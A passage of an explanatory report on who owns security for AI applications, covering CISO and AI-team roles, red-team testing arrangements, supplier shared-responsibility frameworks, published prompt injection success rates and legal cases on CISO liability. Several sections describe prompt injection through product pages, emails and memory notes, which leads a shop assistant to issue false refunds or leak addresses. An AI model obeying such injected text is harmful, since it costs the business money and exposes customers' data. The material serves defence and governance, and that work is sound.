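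Companies are most visibly divided over who owns tool permissions. In Baron's survey, 28% named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% identity teams, while another 9% said there was no clear owner. The AI team has to set the permissions because it knows which orders and tools the assistant needs. The CISO should still be accountable for them, because they determine the largest possible loss. Developers also have a reason to grant broad permissions, since overly narrow ones cause errors on the first day and overly broad ones cause no trouble until an attack or a mistake. In the same survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, although this reflects respondents' impressions, not an audit of permissions.

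The CISO can approve a boundary once, such as "read the signed-in customer's orders and refund up to 100 euros a month", instead of approving every permission. The AI team may then change anything within the boundary, and needs another approval only for a new tool or a higher cap. This avoids most of the delay that developers could object to.

The right to block a release is disputed because the person who uses it is not the one affected by the delay. If the CISO holds back a version for a week, customer service goes a week without its improvements. But the other two candidates for holding this right both want the release, since the head of the AI team has promised it and the head of customer service is waiting for it. The CISO is therefore the better choice, provided that someone else can decide to go ahead despite a known weakness.

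That decision is in the last row of the chart. The head of customer service can weigh faster refunds against a few fraudulent ones, and pays for both out of the same budget. IANS takes a broader view of the CISO's job and concludes that "The AI mission belongs to the CISO", because security leaders combine technical depth, experience with risk and contact with other departments. These are good reasons for the CISO to coordinate the work and explain the risk, but none qualifies a CISO to decide how much refund fraud to tolerate for happier customers. In Deloitte's view, which is closer to the chart, the CISO helps define the controls without becoming the default owner of the business outcome. Neither firm is neutral, since both sell advice to executives.

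However, the head of customer service should be able to accept only some risks. The shop could let them accept the risk of losses up to 5,000 euros, the assistant's daily refund limit, and refer larger risks to the managing director. The managing director should also decide whether to accept the risk of leaking customers' addresses, because part of the harm would fall on customers and would not appear in any department's budget.

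The managing director may not be well prepared for the decision. Okta, which sells identity products, surveyed 306 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and only 31% felt fully aligned with their executives and board on acceptable AI risk. ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what's really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026) reports that 38% of practitioners are confident in their board's understanding of AI risks. For the signature to mean much, the CISO therefore has to describe the weakness and the largest loss in terms that someone outside security can understand.

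The last two rows could still create two accountable people if the CISO blocks a release and the head of customer service accepts its risk. The shop needs a rule for this, such as keeping the block in place until someone entitled to accept the risk does so in a signed record, with the CISO's objection attached. The release then goes out as an exception with an expiry date. This protects the CISO from blame for someone else's decision and prevents a manager from overruling the CISO in an unrecorded conversation.

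### Four ways to organise the work

A chart names who does each task but not whether they have the time. Suppose a company has 20 AI applications and releases a new version of each one every week. A specialist needs three days to test a version by hand. An AI team needs half a day to run an automated attack suite and deal with the results, and the security team needs an hour to check the evidence. On these assumptions, the costs would differ greatly:

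| Arrangement | Staff needed | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The security team does the testing | 12 full-time testers | Skilled testers with no stake in the release |
| AI teams test and security checks the evidence | The equivalent of 2 people in the AI teams and half a person in security | Developers learn of a flaw the same day |
| Security engineers sit inside AI teams | 10 engineers, at one for every two applications | Advice arrives before anyone builds the flaw |
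| A shared platform builds in the protections | Perhaps 5 engineers, and 100 working days to connect the applications | Every connected application gets the same protection |

Central testing fails when a company releases more versions than its testers can test. If the company hires three testers instead of 12, they can test five of the 20 versions released each week. The other 15 have to wait or go out untested, and managers will soon let changes that look small skip testing.

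Many companies would be starting such a team from almost nothing. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), based on a survey of 113 CISOs with the recruitment firm Artico Search, reports that 71% of organisations had not yet tested their AI systems by attacking them, and 37% did not consider it a current priority. Only 16% used red teaming designed for AI. By contrast, 66% had a separate AI policy. The sample is small, but the gap between policy and testing is too large to be due to chance. The toolkit from the group of 30 CISOs has a similar gap. Its 90-day roadmap goes from an inventory to approved production use without a separate step for attacking the application, although its "review process" could include one.

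IANS quotes one of its advisers, Adrian Sanabria, as saying that useful red teaming of a company's own AI applications takes a lot of custom work. Sanabria recommends automating it and running it on every deployment, as developers do with code tests. The custom work is a reason to let AI teams run the tests, because a central team would have to learn the details of 20 applications it did not build.

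If AI teams test and security only checks the evidence, the weakness is that a complete, signed record of an easy test will pass. In one hour, a reviewer can notice that nobody tested attachments, but can't invent a new attack through them. The security team therefore needs some testers of its own. Two testers who each attack a different application every week would cover all 20 applications every ten weeks, and the arrangement would still need fewer than five people in total.

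Security engineers who work inside the AI teams help reduce the silos between AI and security teams, which 33% of security executives in Okta's survey named as a barrier to securing AI. An engineer who attends design meetings can object to an email tool that writes to any address before anyone has built it. After a year, however, the engineer may care about the launch date as much as the rest of the team does, especially if the head of the AI team sets the engineer's pay, so the CISO should keep that decision. Finding these engineers is also difficult, since 39% of the same executives named limits on budget and staff.

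A company platform would give AI teams security protections without requiring them to become experts in prompt injection. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the ways to attack agents have outgrown the expertise of typical developers. It recommends giving developers ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes they can add with a simple call, instead of merely demanding "secure development". The platform could also provide short-lived credentials, logs, a gateway screen and a stop switch.

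But each AI team still has to write and test the rules specific to its application, such as a ban on refunds above the price of the kettle, because a platform cannot determine these on its own. A fault in the platform also affects every application at once, and a team that finds the platform slow may work around it. Such workarounds are a real danger at the 20% of organisations in Okta's survey that leave agents to the team that deployed them, case by case, because the security team may never learn that a new agent exists.

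A shared platform would cost a shop with one AI assistant far more than it saved. The shop's AI team should run the tests, its security team should check the evidence, and an outside firm should attack the assistant once a year. The company with 20 applications should build the platform, because five engineers can do work that 20 teams would otherwise repeat. It should check evidence for the parts that differ between applications and assign its embedded engineers only to the few applications that can move money or read large amounts of personal data.

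### Whether builders should own security

All four arrangements leave open who should have the final say. One view is that the people who build the application should have it and should be responsible for security. A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and only the builders both understand the code and are allowed to change it. Anyone else held responsible for the flaw could only ask them to fix it.

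CISOs' comments at the summits are good evidence for the point about fixing flaws. If a company has a hundred known flaws and nobody to fix them, getting better at finding flaws doesn't help.

If containing the harm counts as a fix, the security team can fix some flaws without changing the application's code. After the false recall, the analyst stopped the refunds and deleted 31 memory notes. The security team can also revoke a credential or remove a permission from a database account. These measures contain the harm, sometimes permanently, but only the AI team could change the refund code so that it held such payments.

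A team that can change the code may also not know what to change. If *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* is right about developers' expertise, developers who are responsible for security without specialist help will fix the flaws they recognise and leave the rest. After the false recall, the AI team's first fix was to label sellers' notes, and it failed its test.

By this argument, the builders should make the repairs and have the time and budget to do so, and the CISO should not be accountable for fixing code that the CISO cannot change. The argument does not justify letting the builders decide whether their own repair worked, because a developer who overlooked the memory when writing the application may well overlook it again when testing.

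### Whether the checker must be independent of the deadline

One reason to have an independent checker is that the AI team has a release date to meet. Suppose the team has promised a new version for Friday, and on Thursday one of 400 test attacks produces a strange result. The team can treat the result as a test error and release on time, or investigate and miss the date. A checker who gains nothing from a Friday release is more likely to investigate.

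Some evidence of the pressure comes from an Okta survey of security executives, which reports that 48% of organisations put innovation before security, as do 61% of those with the least developed controls. Security executives may be quick to see such a preference. Deadlines could plausibly affect how people interpret test results, but the survey did not measure this.

In Heimdal's survey, the mid-level staff who managed AI were less confident than the executives, which suggests that the argument may also be wrong about who is too optimistic. The comparison is loose because these staff were not developers judging their own releases. But if the optimism comes mainly from executives, moving the check from the AI team to the security team does not help much when both report to the executive who promised the release date. A CISO who reports to the CIO may be in that position. In such a company,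 the CISO needs a direct route to the managing director or the board for a disputed release.

A stricter reviewer may not be more accurate. The security team takes the blame for a break-in but gets little credit for a successful launch, so it has a reason to block versions that are safe enough. It also knows less about the application. A reviewer who has never heard of the assistant's memory will not ask who can write to it unless the AI team included it in the threat model.

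This bias has much less effect if the teams agree on the pass condition before the test. The shop's product-page test had such a condition, and an automated gate can apply one without relying on anyone's opinion. Independence matters more when people must use judgement to choose the tests, interpret a strange result or grant an exception.

The chart can therefore accommodate both arguments by making the AI team accountable for testing and fixing its application, and the CISO accountable for deciding whether the evidence justifies a release. A company too small for a separate security team can ask a developer from another product to do the check, as long as that developer is not responsible for meeting the same deadline.

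The security team needs a deadline for its checks too, or the AI team will learn to avoid them. Two working days would be reasonable for an ordinary release. If the security team misses the deadline, the decision should go to the managing director. Approval shouldn't be automatic, although that would be simpler, because the riskiest releases take the longest to check and would be the most likely to go out unchecked.

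## How responsibility is divided with suppliers

The shop's responsibility chart covers only its own teams, but other companies trained the model, own the computers that run it, and write some of the product pages that the assistant reads. An attack can pass through parts that belong to several companies, so the shop needs to settle in advance what each company must do.

### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

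Companies faced a similar question when they moved their software to the cloud, because either the cloud provider or its customer might be to blame for a break-in. The industry's answer was shared responsibility, which divides security work between the two. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion article by someone at a security company, assigns the hardware and the software that divides it among customers to the provider, and data, identities, settings and applications to the customer. The customer is responsible for more when it rents bare computers than when it rents finished software.

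This division works because each side can usually fix its own faults. If a customer leaves a database open to the internet, the customer can close it without the provider's help. AI applications have no such clear division. Suppose hidden text in a seller's product page makes a shop's assistant reveal another customer's address. The model followed the text, the platform passed it on without raising an alarm, the application had a tool that could look up the address, and the shop had put the page in its document store. Those responsible for any of the four could have made the leak less likely, so each can plausibly blame another.

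According to a Security Boulevard article, the author's company reported flaws in several AI tools, and the vendors almost always replied that prompt injection and similar problems were outside the scope of their security programmes. The article gives no names or counts, so it is evidence that vendors give such replies but does not show how often they do.

### The five layers of CoSAI's framework

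The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its AI Shared Responsibility Framework on 26 May 2026 to settle such disputes before an incident. The contributors that CoSAI (2026) names include Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, so suppliers helped to decide what suppliers owe their customers. The framework divides an AI system into five layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
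| AI business and usage | Business decisions, policies and legal obligations | The 100-euro refund cap |
| AI information | Data, and who or what may use it | Order records and sellers' product pages |
| AI application | The software built around the model | The refund tool and the output filter |
| AI platform | Services that host and run models | The cloud service through which the shop reaches the model |
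| AI model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The model itself |

Requirements pass from the top layer to the ones below. For example, if the shop decides that customers may see only their own orders, the application has to enforce that rule, and the platform has to provide a way to identify who is asking. The framework's main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

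### A chatbot that exposes personal data

CoSAI illustrates the layers with a prompt injection that gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties have to answer for different things:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping different customers' processes apart so that the damage cannot spread.
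- The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that uses the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents.

The investigators can then ask which controls failed and who has to repair each one. But the four duties are far from equal. If David C is right that nobody can fully remove prompt injection from current models, the model provider can only reduce the weakness and document it. Access control is the only measure on the list that could have reliably prevented this leak, and it belongs to the application developer. The shop built its own assistant, so it is both the application developer and the organisation using the assistant. Although the attacker fooled the model, most of the repairs would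 therefore fall to the shop.

### How duties move to the customer

The shop could have bought a finished support assistant, built one on a rented platform (as it did), or run a downloaded model on rented computers. CoSAI's tables divide the work roughly like this:

| Duty | Finished software | Rented platform | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the assistant may do and which data it may use | Shop | Shop | Shop |
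| Writing the system instructions | Software seller | Shop | Shop |
| Looking after the retrieved documents | Software seller | Shared | Shop |
| Building the application and its safety systems | Software seller | Shop | Shop |
| Evaluating the model before use | Software seller | Shop | Shop |
| Running the model, with basic screens | Software seller | Platform provider | Shop |
| Providing the computers | Software seller | Platform provider | Cloud provider |

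The first row is the same in every case, because even a shop that buys finished software has to set the refund rules and decide which records to connect. The third row is less convincing for finished software, because the seller of a support product cannot know that the shop's document store contains pages written by strangers.

In a variant for agents, the supplier provides the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, a catalogue of tools and a way for people to intervene. The customer chooses the tools, sets the boundaries and decides when someone should intervene.

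In all of these arrangements, the framework makes the supplier's customer, here the shop, responsible for the text that users type. The shop chose to let strangers write to an assistant that can pay refunds, so this seems fair even when a stranger wrote the email.

The usual names for these services are not used consistently, so a contract should list each party's duties rather than rely on the category name. For example, Security Boulevard uses "infrastructure" for building an agent on a provider's model, which CoSAI would mostly class as using a platform.

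### Whether each activity has one accountable party

CoSAI's tables do not consistently follow its rule. The broadest one compares the five layers across four kinds of service, or 20 combinations. CoSAI marks the customer's part as "shared" in 11 of them. It marks the provider's part as "provider-managed" in all 20, which the legend defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. Yet in seven of those, CoSAI also describes the customer as fully accountable and the provider as offering no default controls, which contradicts that definition.

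Another table lists two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers. The framework explicitly makes the agent platform's provider and the application developer share accountability for the behaviour of the most autonomous agents, including those at the shop assistant's level.

In CoSAI's defence, "shared" means that each side has its own defined obligations, and a layer contains many activities. The framework's more detailed tables split the work into 17 components, such as identity management and integration security, and every one of them has a single accountable party. Most of the problem therefore comes from assigning whole layers at once, and a company can repair it by splitting them. For example, the shop and its platform provider share the platform's prompt injection screen, but they need not share any single task:

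| Activity | Accountable party |
|---|---|
| Keeping the screen running | Platform provider |
| Announcing changes to the detector | Platform provider |
| Sending product pages through it as well as emails | Shop |
| Choosing the threshold and testing it on past emails | Shop |
| Deciding whether refunds continue when the screen is down | Shop |

Dividing responsibility helps only if the boundaries are clear. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for "content filtering" and the application developer for "application safety systems", but a check on the assistant's replies could be either. It also makes the model provider accountable for customising a model, even when the application developer does the work. A provider can hardly be accountable for an adapter that the shop trained on its own data.

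A system can fail even when every part meets its specification. Suppose a shop's model resists 97% of prompt injections, as its documentation states, the platform works as promised, and the refund tool issues every refund the model triggers. The shop still pays false claims because nobody compared the model's 3% failure rate with the amount the tool could spend. Someone has to be accountable for how the parts work together, because more detailed responsibility tables would not prevent this failure.

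CoSAI partly addresses this problem with the example of an agent that negotiates contracts for a financial firm. The platform provider is responsible for the engine, the developer for the limits on what the agent may agree to, and the firm for the business rules. CoSAI says the firm should settle in advance who is responsible if the agent accepts terms that nobody authorised, but does not say who that should be.

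### The AI Controls Matrix and the agent owner

The Cloud Security Alliance starts from a list of controls instead of the layers of a system. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix, the catalogue behind the STAR for AI programme, divides 247 control objectives among five roles:

- the cloud service provider
- the model provider
- the orchestrated service provider, which works between the models and the applications
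- the application provider
- the AI customer

One company can have several roles. The shop is an application provider because it builds the assistant, and an AI customer because it uses AI services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes an application provider responsible and accountable for the controls in its own infrastructure and products. Under the guidelines, its risk-based assessments should focus on integration security, checking inputs and outputs, and protecting users.

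The matrix is easier to turn into a checklist than CoSAI's framework because a company can pick out the controls for its roles. CoSAI's layers are more useful after an incident, when investigators need to trace a failure to whoever can repair it.

The guidelines also call for further assessments after significant changes, such as deploying a new model. If the model provider withdraws the version the shop uses, the shop may therefore have to pay for a new assessment as well as repeat its tests. This is a good reason to require notice of withdrawals in the contract.

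The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that it designed the matrix for AI services in general, not for agents, which keep memories, hand work to other agents and use other organisations' tools. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, released in June 2026, proposes that every agent have an "agent owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The owner can pay others to do the work but is still accountable for the result.

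Suppose the shop's assistant asks a delivery company's agent to redirect a parcel, and that agent sends it to the wrong house. As the agent owner, the shop would have to put things right with its customer, because it chose to hand over the task. It could then seek compensation from the delivery company. This arrangement makes the shop responsible even for failures that can't be traced to a single component, and so gives it a reason to check how the components work together.

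The shop can accept full accountability towards its customers and still use CoSAI's more detailed division of responsibility in its contracts with suppliers. As owner, it may have to answer for things it can neither see nor change, such as a model provider replacing a model under the same name. Suppliers might also use its accountability as an excuse to promise less. Both problems are serious, but they concern what the suppliers owe the shop, and they don't justify making a customer with a missing parcel argue with four companies.

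### What evidence to ask for

The minimum evidence that CoSAI suggests depends on the kind of supplier. The last column adds requests that would suit the shop.

| Supplier | CoSAI's suggested minimum | Also worth requesting |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model card, training data documents, bias evaluations, red team results and a list of software components | Prompt injection results for each kind of use, and how long each version will remain available |
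| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type 2 report, summary of a penetration test and promised response times for incidents | Proof that the report covers the AI service, and notice of changes to screens |
| Agent platform provider | Descriptions of the agent's behaviour and of how people can override it, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report | Results of the latest override test |
| Seller of finished AI software | Everything above that applies to its product | The names of its own AI suppliers, and a test copy that the shop may attack |

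A model card is the provider's own description of a model, including its uses, test results and limitations. Like most items in the middle column, it describes the supplier's product in general, not the shop's application.

The test copy matters most when the shop buys finished software, because the shop cannot inspect the code or the system instructions. A small software company may agree to provide one to win the contract. A large model provider is unlikely to negotiate with the shop, so the shop will have to compare the documents and standard terms that different providers publish.

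### What model providers report about prompt injection

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents called system cards with their major models, and these include prompt injection tests. Anthropic's results vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

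Later models resisted attacks better. VentureBeat reports that in the browser agent tests in Claude Opus 4.8's system card, dated 28 May 2026, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, compared with 50.7% without safeguards for the older Sonnet 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

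OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately, and counts an attack as indirect if it reaches the model through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update. OpenAI generated the direct attacks for that update with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the October results for a newer model. OpenAI published those results as the share of attacks that failed, so the table converts them into attack success rates.

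| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
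| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attacks | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |

These figures go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, whose system card has a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A customer of any provider needs the results for the exact version it uses.

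### Why the figures do not carry over to the shop

The results for Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the setting. A buyer who read only the coding result would expect no attacks to succeed, but the last graphical result suggests that most attackers who keep trying would succeed. The shop's assistant neither writes code nor operates a graphical interface, so neither result applies to it.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt in the graphical test had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one success in 200 attempts would be almost certain. The actual figure was 78.6%, which suggests that every attempt failed in some scenarios while attempts succeeded easily in others. The shop cannot tell which of these scenarios its own assistant would resemble.

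The shop may also lack the safeguards that produced the best results. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, those safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. Because the shop reaches its model through a cloud platform, it has to ask whether the same safeguards operate there. Model settings can also matter. With safeguards on, turning off the extra reasoning that Opus 4.8 does before acting reduced the rate to zero in all 129 test environments.

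Because OpenAI distinguishes between direct and indirect attacks, the shop could also choose the wrong failure rate without knowing it. An injection in a customer's email resembles a direct attack if the shop's code passes the email to the model as a user's message, but an indirect one if the model fetches the email with a tool. GPT-6 Sol's failure rates for the two differ by a factor of almost 300.

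Comparing providers is even harder because they run different tests, so Claude Fable 5's 0.41% in coding and GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% for indirect attacks do not show that Claude Fable 5 is safer. Some tests are also too easy. According to VentureBeat, the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models have "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, meaning scores are too close to perfect to reveal much.

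Finally, the published failure rates don't measure what happens after the model fails. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, the shop's second product-page test would have produced about 11 unwanted refund requests instead of six, but the refund code would still have held them all. The shop can use the rates to tell whether a new version is worse than the last, but it should not raise its refund cap because of them.

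### The shop's supplier contracts

CoSAI's framework assigns accountability but leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts, so it advises companies to make sure their contracts at each boundary between layers cover consequences and remedies. The shop has contracts with its model provider, its platform provider and outside sellers. The framework counts anyone who supplies data that a model uses at runtime as a data provider. This includes the sellers, who supply such data whenever they edit a product page, though the shop's purchasing staff may not think of them as AI suppliers.

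| Supplier | Terms to seek | What the shop still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A fixed model version, 90 days' notice before its withdrawal, test results for each version, and prompt warning of new weaknesses | Repeat its own attack suite and limit the assistant's tools |
| Platform provider | Notice of an incident within 24 hours, logs that the shop can export and delete on its own schedule, and notice of changes to screens | Set permissions, test the screen and run the output filter |
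| Outside sellers | No hidden text or instructions to software, the right to remove a page at once, and repayment of losses that a page causes | Treat every page as untrusted |

After the false recall, the shop's contract with the seller would have been the most useful. Under the terms in the table, the shop could have removed the page immediately and asked for the 440 euros back. A claim against the model provider would have been much weaker. By publishing a failure rate of nearly 3%, the provider had told its customers that some injections would work, so another successful injection would hardly count as a broken promise.

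A right to compensation may also cover very little of a large loss. Suppose the shop pays the model provider 1,500 euros a month, and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees, or 18,000 euros. One attack on the version of the assistant with broad access could cost the shop 1,250,000 euros. Even if the provider accepted full blame and paid the maximum, the shop would recover less than 1.5% of that. With narrow access, the largest loss from one injection is 105 euros, which is hardly enough to justify a legal claim.

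The shop should therefore use its limited bargaining power to get things it cannot build itself. Advance notice of a model change is more valuable than a higher limit on compensation, because it gives the AI team time to test the replacement. If the provider refuses to give notice, the shop can choose one that does, or pause automatic refunds whenever its nightly test prompts show an unexpected change in the model's answers.

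## Legal duties and personal liability

Contracts decide which company pays when something fails. The law adds duties that the shop cannot sign away, and in rare cases it punishes a person as well as a company. CISOs often speak of all this as "liability", but it covers three different things. Suppose the shop's assistant emails one customer's address to another:

| | Where it comes from | Who can enforce it | After the leaked address |
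|---|---|---|---|
| The company's legal duty | Statutes, regulators' rules and contracts | Regulators, courts, customers | The shop may have to report the leak and compensate the customer |
| The CISO's duty to the employer | The employment contract and company law | The shop | The managing director can ask why the output filter missed the address, and can discipline the CISO |
| The CISO's personal liability | Laws that apply to individuals, such as criminal and securities law | Prosecutors, regulators, sometimes investors | None, unless the CISO did something such as hiding the leak |

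Security laws mostly bind companies. For most security failures in AI applications, the company is responsible under those laws, and a CISO who made an honest mistake is accountable only to the employer.

Broadly, chief information security officers owe their employer a duty to do the job with reasonable care, be honest, and tell superiors about serious problems. In a 2023 case about a McDonald's executive, a court in Delaware, where many US companies are registered, held that officers must watch for and report serious problems in their own area. An officer breaches that duty only by acting in bad faith, so missing an attack is not in itself a breach.

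### Rules that require protection or testing

Whether the law requires a company to protect or test an AI application depends on what the application does, who sells it and where. Three of these rules are recent or recently revised, and one is older:

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | When it applies | The shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Cybersecurity suited to the risk, including measures against AI-specific attacks | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products | Not covered |
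| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Secure design, regular security tests, security updates | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Not covered |
| New York's financial cybersecurity rule | Banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state | Monitoring, yearly penetration tests, yearly certification | Now | Not covered |
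| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 32 | Companies that handle personal data | Security suited to the risk, and regular checks that it works | Since May 2018 | Covered |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for the protections AI applications need. A high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered models, leaks of confidential data, and inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not name prompt injection, but it would be hard to argue that the last of these categories excludes it.

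The Act lists hiring and credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but not ordinary customer support. A recruiter's AI system that approves job applicants is therefore high-risk, and the CV with hidden text that David C describes would fall under Article 15.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses on that list, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a regulation postponing them came into force six days earlier. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are built into products or serve as their safety components. A supplier that advertises compliance with Article 15 today is therefore describing its preparations for duties that do not yet apply. The claim may still be useful to a buyer, since a hiring system bought now will probably be in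 use when they do.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that a company puts on the market, so it doesn't cover the assistant, which the shop built for its own use. If the shop sold a voice-controlled kettle under its own brand, it would count as the manufacturer. Since September, it would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the kettle.

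New York's rule matters to CISOs elsewhere because it requires a CISO's signature. By 15 April each year, a covered company must tell the state's Department of Financial Services whether it materially complied during the previous calendar year. If it did not, it must say where it fell short and when it will fix the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO must both sign the statement, and the company must keep the supporting evidence for five years.

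The department's October 2024 guidance on AI adds no requirements. It explains how companies should apply the existing ones to attackers' use of AI and to their own. For example, it suggests that companies consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract personal data. The work behind the certification should therefore include any AI application that handles such data, even though the rule was not written for AI.

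The shop has to comply with the GDPR, the oldest of the four. The GDPR leaves the choice of tests to the company, so a data protection authority investigating the leaked address would ask what the shop had done and whether it was reasonable. The evidence file would be the shop's best answer. The shop must also report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

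### Joseph Sullivan and Uber

The best-known conviction of a security chief followed a data breach but was not for the breach itself. Joseph Sullivan joined Uber as chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was investigating an earlier breach there. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), describes what followed.

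In October 2016, hackers found login keys in Uber's private code and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The attack closely resembled the one the FTC was already investigating, and Sullivan had recently testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and several colleagues instead tracked down the hackers, who signed an agreement describing the theft as research for Uber's bug bounty programme and received $100,000. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017 he falsely told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

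A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing of a serious crime and concealing it. He was sentenced to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan argued that the agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access. The judges rejected this because access must be authorised when it happens. If an intruder copies a shop's order records, a CISO cannot turn the theft into a security test by paying a bounty the following week. The judges left open whether a bounty programme can authorise qualified researchers in advance.

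Sullivan also argued that the jury should have had to find that he personally had a duty to disclose information to the FTC. Nobody disputed that Uber had such a duty, and under US law a person who deliberately causes a company to break its duty can be guilty without sharing that duty. The judges were certain the jury must have found that Sullivan did this, so they did not decide whether he had a duty of his own. Uber's chief executive at the time knew of the breach, but this did not help Sullivan. Telling the chief executive about a breach is therefore no defence for a CISO who then helps to conceal it from the regulator.

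### SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

The other leading case ended without a verdict. SolarWinds, which makes network management software, disclosed in December 2020 that attackers had compromised its product. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, for fraud and internal control failures.

A judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. The only claims to survive concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* quotes the judge's finding that the statement's descriptions of access controls and passwords were, "as pled", "materially misleading by a wide margin".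 The SEC alleged that Brown knew the statement was wrong and approved it anyway, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*.

"As pled" means that the judge assumed the accusations were true and asked whether they would break the law if proved. The SEC never had to prove them, because it dropped the case on 20 November 2025 on terms that prevent it from bringing the same claims again. In return, SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to claim their legal fees, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC calls the dismissal an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The outcome therefore neither establishes that Brown did anything wrong nor protects another CISO who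 approves a false statement.

### False and missing statements

Both cases came to turn on what people said about security, or failed to say, and not on whether attackers got in. A CISO can't prevent every successful prompt injection, but can decline to approve a sentence that is untrue. At the shop, that means comparing public claims, customers' questionnaires and reports to authorities with the evidence file before they go out:

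| Draft statement | What is wrong with it | A statement the shop could support |
|---|---|---|
| "Our assistant is secure against prompt injection" | Nobody can promise this for current models | "The assistant can read only the signed-in customer's orders, and its refunds have a fixed limit" |
| "We replace all credentials every 90 days" | One key is seven months old, and the file records it | "Access tokens expire after 15 minutes. We are replacing one older key by 31 January" |
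| "No customer data left the company" | The logs go back only 14 days and the attack began three weeks ago | "We found no sign of a leak in the last 14 days and cannot check the week before" |

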